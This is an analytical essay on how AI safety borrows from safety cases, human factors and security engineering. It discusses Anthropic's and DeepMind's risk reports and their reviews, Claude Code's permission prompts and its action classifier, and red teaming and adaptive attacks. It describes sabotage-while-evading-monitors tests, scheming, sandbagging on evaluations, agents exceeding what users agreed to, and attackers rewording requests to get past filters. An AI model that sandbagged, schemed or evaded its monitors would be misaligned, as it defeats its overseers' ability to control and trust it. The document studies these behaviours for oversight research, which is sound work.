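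One of those claims was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone asks it to. Anthropic (2025) supported this partly by noting that earlier models had similar limits and partly with three tests. The first gave the model an innocent task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing first, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. The second asked it to do machine-learning research badly on purpose, and it generally either sabotaged the work often enough for the monitor to catch it or did a perfectly adequate job. The third asked it to sabotage its work rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once, and it did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. Anthropic acknowledged an obvious defeater, that better prompting might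 have drawn out more skill.

An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote a critique. METR read the unredacted report, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to the claim about hidden reasoning. METR thought the claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered, and that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't make obvious. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic revised the report in response.

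Anthropic deliberately avoided the name "safety case". Bowman and colleagues wrote that it might imply they had met a risk level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the level they saw. Anthropic could not reach a consensus on a probability. Bowman added that in other fields the term suggests rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics. That overstates how much other fields rely on statistics, since Feakins and colleagues count qualitative argument as an accepted method in safety engineering too. There may also be a political reason to avoid the name. Clymer has advised people in the United States to say "risk assessments" instead, because "safety case" reminds policymakers of slow, burdensome regulation.

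The team spent most of the six months gathering information. They asked who would see a strange action by the model, whom that person would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. These are close to the questions an STPA analyst asks about feedback and control, though the team arrived at them differently. The answers showed that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered for two or three of the pathways.

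None of this affected the release of Opus 4 in May 2025, five months before the report. Anthropic described the pilot as practice, and its policy did not yet require such a document.

### The later reports

Anthropic then promised a similar report for every future model that advances the frontier. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report about AI that automates research and development, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low.

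The next report, in August 2026, covered February to July and had grown to 186 pages. By then Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about this risk, including that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

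In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes guessed that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

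Their reasoning matters more than the verdict because an argument that depends on what a model can't do weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic will eventually need stronger evidence about its safeguards or its training. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar split judgment on automated research. METR judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

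For its October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its November review, it also had extensive non-public data. METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence. In October, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

### Whether the record of other industries carries over

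Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety and law at the University of York, asked whether AI researchers had borrowed enough of the method to justify borrowing it at all. They reconstructed the reasoning in Clymer's and Buhl's papers:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries have useful techniques that people can transfer to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.

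The first step is true, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the lack of empirical evidence, so it is a record of use more than of proven success. The York researchers concentrate on the second step. If developers adopt the name "safety case" without the process behind it, the history of safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft does not support their documents.

The largest missing part, on this account, is evidence from the whole life of the system. Clymer and colleagues limited their framework to decisions about deployment within a set "deployment window". A developer following it tests a finished model and argues that it's safe because the tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI company could provide similar evidence by recording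 what it left out of the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or how it weighed a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Hazard identification is also weak. Clymer and colleagues confined their analysis to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If developers found that they had given a model slightly the wrong goal, a safety engineer would log the error as a hazard immediately and then ask how bad the consequences could be. Under a catastrophe threshold, it's unclear whether the error would count as a hazard before someone could foresee harm on that scale, or who would decide.

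Some of the borrowing was also careless. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without the connecting argument that the notation is meant to show. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers look at "risk cases" alongside safety cases. The York researchers point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. Other AI researchers have since concluded that "testing can stop" once a developer has one compelling argument. Engineers call a document written with that attitude "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided.

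This is a strong criticism of the early papers, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. The York researchers say that borrowing loses its justification if no relevant technique is carried over, and some techniques were. Anthropic wrote out its claims and invited outsiders to attack them. A company can also have good reasons to put its argument in writing, whatever happened in the nuclear industry. The August 2026 report includes evidence from development, in a claim about whether the particular training processes could have produced hidden misalignment, although a large part of the case still depends on examining finished models.

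Feakins and colleagues offer a modest alternative. They drew a GSN diagram for two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The diagram's branches cover development, deployment and the period after deployment, but the evidence comes from published research rather than from a single real model. They also accept that many of their discipline's quantitative methods would be hard to apply to frontier AI.

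### Engineers test Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a more definite case for engineers to examine. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so they concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

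In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months trying to find flaws in this argument. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield had developed with Rushby. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other's doubts. Then they checked what it covered, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, searched each step for defeaters and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the case is inadequate.

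The safety case lacked basic information. Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant one research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

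They also challenged the assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, and nobody at either company was hiding anything. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. The CrowdStrike crash meets the threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A scheming model could presumably submit a bad update that looks like an honest mistake, and ordinary checks might let it through in the same way.

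The three counter-cases go after different supports of the argument:

- **The tests.** A model might deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and Google DeepMind had not ruled this out. The tests of situational awareness were also narrow, and the tests of stealth overlapped.
- **Human oversight.** Phuong and colleagues compared the model with employees whom the company already supervises. An AI can work much faster than an employee, many copies of it can make the same mistake at once, and its output may exceed what people can review. Its supervisors are also prone to automation bias and alert fatigue.
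- **The organisation.** In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, testing the product is never enough. Companies also have to justify how they built it and how they manage safety, and the published case contained nothing on either.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed these particular tasks because it lacked the skills, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the skills that matter in real use. This distinction is the review's most useful finding, and it applies to nearly every argument that a model is safe because it did badly on a test.

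The reviewers' findings warrant some caution. They applied standards suited to a release decision, but couldn't establish whether the case had played any part in releasing Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. They also found that formally weighing the evidence was a valuable exercise but produced nothing they could use directly. They praised the case as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

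### Doubts inside the field

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, doubts that companies will make convincing safety cases when they most need them. In 2025 he estimated that if a company built an AI within four years that surpassed the best human experts, there was a less than 20% chance that the company could make a high-assurance safety case for it. Such a case is a thorough and auditable argument that existential risk is very low.

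The difficulty is partly security, since the company would have to protect the model from the world's best-resourced state hackers, and partly scheming. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that all the evidence on scheming would come out favourably, and even if it did, he would still see around a 3% chance that the model was scheming. The company would then need further evidence or safeguards to cut that risk about twelvefold, to the 0.25% he used as an illustrative limit. He expected companies to carry on without a safety case, because a pause of several years would leave them unable to compete, and he thought a company more responsible than its rivals probably should carry on.

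These numbers are one researcher's judgment, and they concern a far more dangerous system than Opus 4. Still, Anthropic's experience so far is consistent with them. Anthropic did not claim to have met a fixed level of risk for Opus 4, and METR found that the safety case for a stronger model was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

Greenblatt also worries that a researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, and that readers may take a long, orderly document as stronger assurance than it is. He would rather companies report the evidence on risk, whichever way it points. Clymer agrees that risk reports are the better aim for now, but he has found writing safety cases useful for his own thinking. It made him take seriously failures too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear among millions of users.

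Feakins and colleagues respond that Greenblatt has described paper safety, a fault engineers have been arguing about for years. They think a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical remedy. Following Leveson, they assumed their job was to show that the system was *unsafe*, to counter the bias of those who wrote the case. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on early evidence and demanding reviewers. A company that can choose its reviewers, limit what they see and release the model first can avoid most of this scrutiny.

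### A document that can come last

That freedom probably explains much of why the safety case has spread further than hazard analysis. Both take months of skilled work, but a company can write a safety case after training, using tests it has already run, while the model is already on sale. The product managers Rismani and colleagues interviewed feared assessments that delay a launch, and a report published five months after the launch can't delay it. Hazard analysis produces requirements for the design and for who has authority over whom, which are most useful early, when they can still disrupt development.

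Safety cases could also draw on work that AI safety researchers were already doing. Tests of dangerous capabilities, interpretability and AI control could each supply part of the argument, so nobody had to drop a research programme to take part. Companies and governments were also already asking whether a particular model was safe enough to release, which is the question a safety case addresses.

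Anthropic now uses the method regularly, which is enough for a foothold, though Anthropic alone accounts for most of it. There is less evidence that the method influences decisions. The pilot did lead Anthropic to change how it trains models so that their written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor, but the change came too late for Opus 4.

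## Human factors and the limits of human supervision

Many arguments that an AI system is safe depend on a person watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case doubted that people could keep up with a system that works faster than they do. Human factors specialists studied this problem decades before AI agents existed, in control rooms and cockpits where machines did the work and people supervised them.

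### What automation does to the person watching

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Citing experiments that N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

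Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an automatic controller during a fault doesn't have that time. Automation doesn't always make people less aware, though. In one study she reviewed, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less in abnormal flying conditions but more when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think.

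Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A writer who accepts a spellchecker's wrong correction makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a misspelling because the spellchecker didn't underline it makes an error of omission. In a 2012 review of studies of computer advice to clinicians, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice leads clinicians to make errors of commission.

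Bainbridge's "ironies" are results that are the opposite of what the designer expected. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. They install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Skills also fade without practice, so a once expert operator may be inexperienced when a fault occurs. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed three areas where technology is critical and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

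### "A human in the loop" as a testable claim

Companies and lawmakers often promise "a human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what a system does. The phrase doesn't specify how much harm that person prevents. At a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the US National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described a case in which people could oversee driverless cars but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash.

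When OpenAI launched an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before it does anything important. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reply that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. They argue that a supervisor needs to know the system's abilities and limits, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the agents they observed, developers mostly gave users ways to intervene and did less to help them understand the agent and follow its actions well enough to use those controls.

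*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, "a person approves every action" is a claim about how well that person prevents harm. Testing it requires showing reviewers dangerous actions and counting how many they stop.

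### Claude Code's permission prompts

Anthropic ran such a test on users of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asked for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97%.

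A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which was never run.

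The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed about the same throughout.

The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were obviously dangerous, so 13.6% is a very poor result. The decline over a session is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest.

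The table applies Anthropic's counts to 1,000 dangerous commands.

| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A person | 864 |
| The classifier | 110 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 95 |
| Both, from Anthropic's head-to-head counts | 104 |

The figure of 95 comes from multiplying the two failure rates, 0.864 and 0.110. That is correct only if a person is as likely to catch a command that the classifier missed as any other command. In the experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people stopped only six of those, about 5%. The other 110 got past both, which is 104 per 1,000. Adding a person to the classifier therefore stopped about six more commands per thousand, compared with the 15 expected if their errors were independent. Some dangerous commands presumably look harmless to both people and models.

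Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions where the classifier reviewed actions instead. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work and because another model graded the harm.

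Anthropic chose the test and published the comparison, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the classifier. Fewer prompts let Claude work for hours without a user present, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes).

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, independently supports the finding about people. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and it cannot show how many dangerous actions got through. But by their own account, these developers were careful with code and did not reliably take the same care with actions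 such as running a command or reading a file full of passwords.

### Replacing the supervisor

Anthropic accepted that people are poor at reviewing Claude Code's actions and gave most of that job to the classifier. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions have defaulted to "auto mode". The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. When it blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

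OpenAI had made a similar change in April. Codex, now the name of its coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so users had to answer three requests instead of the 720 they would have answered before.

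The measurements make a strong case for automated review, and so does the behavior of users annoyed by permission prompts. Without an automated reviewer, many users would realistically have no reviewer. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff using Codex let it run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

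Even a conscientious person has limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers 500. In its model, the system that refers 500 can be less safe, because routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous one needs. The result was calculated from an assumed pattern of fatigue, and no human reviewers took part, but it fits what Anthropic measured.

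Bainbridge would have accepted part of the remedy, because she wrote that people can't watch for rare faults and an automatic alarm has to do it. But she also asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

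The person who gave the instruction is best placed to say what it meant, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look innocent. The return to manual approval is also a weak point, because it hands control to someone who may have stopped following the session hours earlier, just when the agent is repeatedly attempting things it should not do. Bainbridge had described the same problem in plant operators who take over during a fault.

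### Redesigning the supervisor's task

A human factors specialist would start by asking whether anyone could do the supervisor's job well in its current form. In Anthropic's own figures, users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that the form matters. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch danger, but it does show that the same users will push back when they have something meaningful to judge.

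Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an agent for long periods wears away the attention and skill that supervision needs. They collect remedies from human factors and related research:

- The reviewer records a decision before seeing what the agent recommends.
- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together.
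- The organisation plants known errors, and gives reviewers who miss them a break or more training.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Nobody approves work from which they stand to benefit.

For the coding agent that repairs live servers, this could mean that the engineer first writes down which accounts the repair should affect. The agent would then prepare its changes without applying them, and the engineer would compare the complete list of changes with the note instead of answering 60 separate questions about shell commands.

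Passi and Singh give an example of a well-chosen check. They observed a biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on fruit fly data. In one task, an agent had to compare the flies' average speed with a light on and off. Its answer was within the permitted error, but it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The researchers discovered this only by reviewing the agent's steps.

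In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher made a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If the lines did not alternate, he could see that something was wrong without reading the agent's log. Such logs can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a group of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, more than 7,000 words, to answer one geography question. However, the plot could still look plausible with a labelling error of a single video frame.

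Anthropic designed the classifier's task with similar care. When it showed the classifier everything, including Claude's explanations and the results of its commands, the classifier performed worse. Anthropic then removed both, partly so that Claude couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The human testers got the ordinary prompt, so the experiment shows that a classifier with a carefully designed task does better than people with a badly designed one. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports how people would do with a better task, the comparison that matters most for choosing between the remedies.

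The advocates of redesign have less evidence than Anthropic on their main point. Mitchell and colleagues draw their mechanisms from many settings, and a few of these are their own untested proposals. They concede that planting errors and timing reviewers are forms of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that curb over-reliance. Extra checks can also do harm. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

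A classifier makes more sense for routine commands that arrive by the hundred, since people are unlikely to read them all however the prompts are arranged. Redesign is better for the few decisions that depend on what the user wanted or that nobody can undo. An organisation can combine the two, and Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks on their own list. But filtering changes the work that remains. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff lost the breaks that those calls had given them between difficult ones, and their stress and anxiety rose. Someone who sees only the requests that a classifier can't decide might need more time for each one and more background than a permission prompt provides.

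### The precedent of explainable AI

AI researchers had already tried to help human supervisors through explainable AI, the study of how to show people why a model produced a particular output. One aim was to help people judge when to trust the model, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that later user studies found explanations can increase over-reliance. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that users rarely study the details.

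Explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. The fruit-fly plot is easy to check in this sense, but a page of the model's reasoning often isn't. People also relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. These results came from studies of people and models working together. Tests of the model alone could not have shown that a more informative system might lead to worse decisions.

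### Automation bias in law and official reports

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal justice. Providers must design such a system so that its overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

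They also find the provision weak. It requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible but does not require anyone to show that the bias has fallen. The duty lies with the provider, but the organisation that uses the system largely controls workload, training and incentives, which also cause the bias. The provision is also difficult to enforce, because a regulator needs to know what the right decision was to prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine. The European Parliament had gone further in an earlier opinion, where it cited experiments on over-reliance, warned that a human in the loop is not always a workable safeguard, and called for safety by design.

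The survey by Wu and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that awareness is enough to make people careful. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The knowledge itself may not have made anyone careless, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

Official bodies have otherwise mostly spread the research, and the two discussed here cannot make companies change features such as permission prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites classic studies of automation bias alongside newer ones on mammography and national security. The National Academies held a workshop series on human and organisational factors in AI risk. Its June 2024 speakers came mainly from universities, and David Bates of Harvard worried that people would supervise AI less closely as it became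 more accurate.

### Words, one experiment and a product decision

The vocabulary of human factors is now common in AI safety, but its methods are much less common. Anthropic's experiment did use such a method. It showed people a rare danger under controlled conditions and recorded how often they noticed it, much as vigilance researchers do. The result supported a decision about a major product, though that decision also served the company's commercial interests.

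Neither Anthropic's two posts nor OpenAI's post mentions human factors research. "Approval fatigue" looks like a reinvention, since Bainbridge could have predicted the effect. Human factors has yet to gain a foothold in AI safety, because one published experiment doesn't amount to regular use. Anthropic used the discipline's method to measure the failure, then chose a remedy that required no further knowledge of people.

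## Security engineering and the assumption of an adversary

The commands that Anthropic used to test its Claude Code classifier were obviously dangerous. A security engineer would want to know how the classifier performs against an attacker who keeps rewriting a command until it gets through. Security engineers design systems to withstand such attackers, and AI safety has borrowed more from their field than from system safety engineering or human factors.

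### What an adversary changes

Engineers who deal with accidents can often work with averages. If a valve sticks once in 10,000 uses, it will probably go on sticking about that often. An attacker searches for the one use in 10,000 that makes the valve stick, then repeats it. Security engineers therefore ask how badly a system can fail when someone is trying to make it fail, and they can learn little about this from its average performance.

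No system can withstand every attacker, so security engineers start with a threat model. For a coding agent that repairs live servers, the threat model might describe a customer who wants other customers' records and can hide instructions to the agent in a fault report, but can't log in to the servers. The company running the agent could then screen fault reports for hidden instructions. Screening wouldn't stop an employee who takes a bribe, and a written threat model makes it easy to see that this attacker was left out.

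Security engineers also assume that attackers know how the defence works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. A cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows its whole design but not the key, because an army can change a stolen key much faster than it can replace its cipher machines.

A filter that blocks almost every attack can still fail against an adversary who keeps trying. Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making a weapon, and a user rewords each blocked request and tries again. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from refusals and can publish any wording that works. The company can reduce the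 risk by limiting retries, for instance by closing an account after a few suspicious requests.

Anthropic had a similar experience in February 2025, when it invited the public to try to beat a filter it had built that let through only 4.4% of automated attacks. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model, and four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge. That is a respectable result for a filter, but the defense would have failed if even one of those four had been a real attacker.

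### Defences that didn't last

The assumption of an adversary reached modern machine learning through image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and his colleagues changed photographs too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier then labelled a school bus an ostrich. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Earlier that year Battista Biggio and colleagues, who studied the security of machine learning, had used similar attacks against software that detects malicious PDF files.

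Researchers proposed many defences, and usually tested them against attacks that already existed. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs an attack for it. Nicholas Carlini, who trained in computer security at Berkeley, helped make testing against adaptive attacks standard. In 2017 he and his supervisor, David Wagner, examined ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and evaded them all. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on the same weak idea, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

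By 2020 researchers knew they were supposed to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues then examined 13 defences and broke them all, although most of the inventors had tried to do such testing. In 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 defences for language models. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

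The attackers chose which defences to study, so these counts aren't a fair sample of all defences. They are still good evidence that inventors judge their own defences poorly, even when they try to be strict. Adaptive testing has reached the second degree of uptake, regular use of the method, at least in research. Practitioners have also moved into the field, including Carlini, who went to Google and then, in 2025, to Anthropic. Some researchers now also treat the model itself as a possible untrusted insider.

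### Red teaming without a stated adversary

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name "red teaming" to the 1960s, when American military planners had a "red team" act as the Soviet Union against a "blue team" acting as the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the practice and kept its central step of modeling a particular adversary and looking at the system from that adversary's position.

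AI companies adopted red teaming quickly. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet held. President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn, which President Trump has since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times. In a survey of AI company staff cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% agreed that companies should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

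AI red-teaming lost much of security engineering's focus on an adversary. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at DEF CON. Some had a specific goal, such as finding risks to national security, but more had a broad one, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped that a broad goal would produce varied attacks, but it didn't always, because people with 30 to 50 minutes for a task tended to return to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. An attacker with a month could also pursue harms that are harder to produce.

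The research literature had the same weakness. Of 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harm people dispute, such as offensive text, and just 19 dealt only with outputs that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as leaked private data. The attacker's assumed abilities also varied. In some papers the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data.

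There was no standard for reporting results either. Anthropic published a full set of 38,961 attacks from one exercise, but only half of the six cases came with any public examples of harmful behaviour. Readers often could not tell whether a company had fixed the problems its testers found. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues suggest this is because internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, given their employer's interests, while outside teams that might recommend it lack the power to block one.

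Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming, offered as an answer to every risk, verges on "security theater". They relied on public documents about six early cases, and companies may well have done more in private. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Some companies have since become more explicit about the attackers they have in mind. Microsoft's red team, for example, describes a common scheme for threat models in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) and tests whole products as well as models on their own. Red teaming has plainly reached the third degree of uptake, with specialists on staff, but the six cases contain no sign of the fourth, power over decisions.

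### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans, so theft would defeat most other safeguards at once. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a report on preventing such theft for RAND, an American research organisation. One member of the team, Dan Lahav, came from a security company. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each.

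Its five security levels are really five threat models:

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The levels gave companies and their critics a common scale for how much protection is enough. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels in its recommendations for protecting model weights. Anthropic had its own scale, which also defined protection by the attackers it was meant to stop. The standard it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covered criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

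One of Anthropic's measures for meeting that standard limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. The measure works even if the thief knows about it, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

On paper this is the fourth degree of uptake, because Anthropic's policy allowed it to use a sufficiently capable model only if it met the security standard. But Anthropic also wrote the standard, and Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the company had loosened the requirement about insiders roughly a week before announcing that Opus 4 met it. The company may have had good reasons, since it is extremely hard to stop a determined employee who works with the weights every day. Even so, the security team has limited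 power if the company can change a requirement in the week it falls due.

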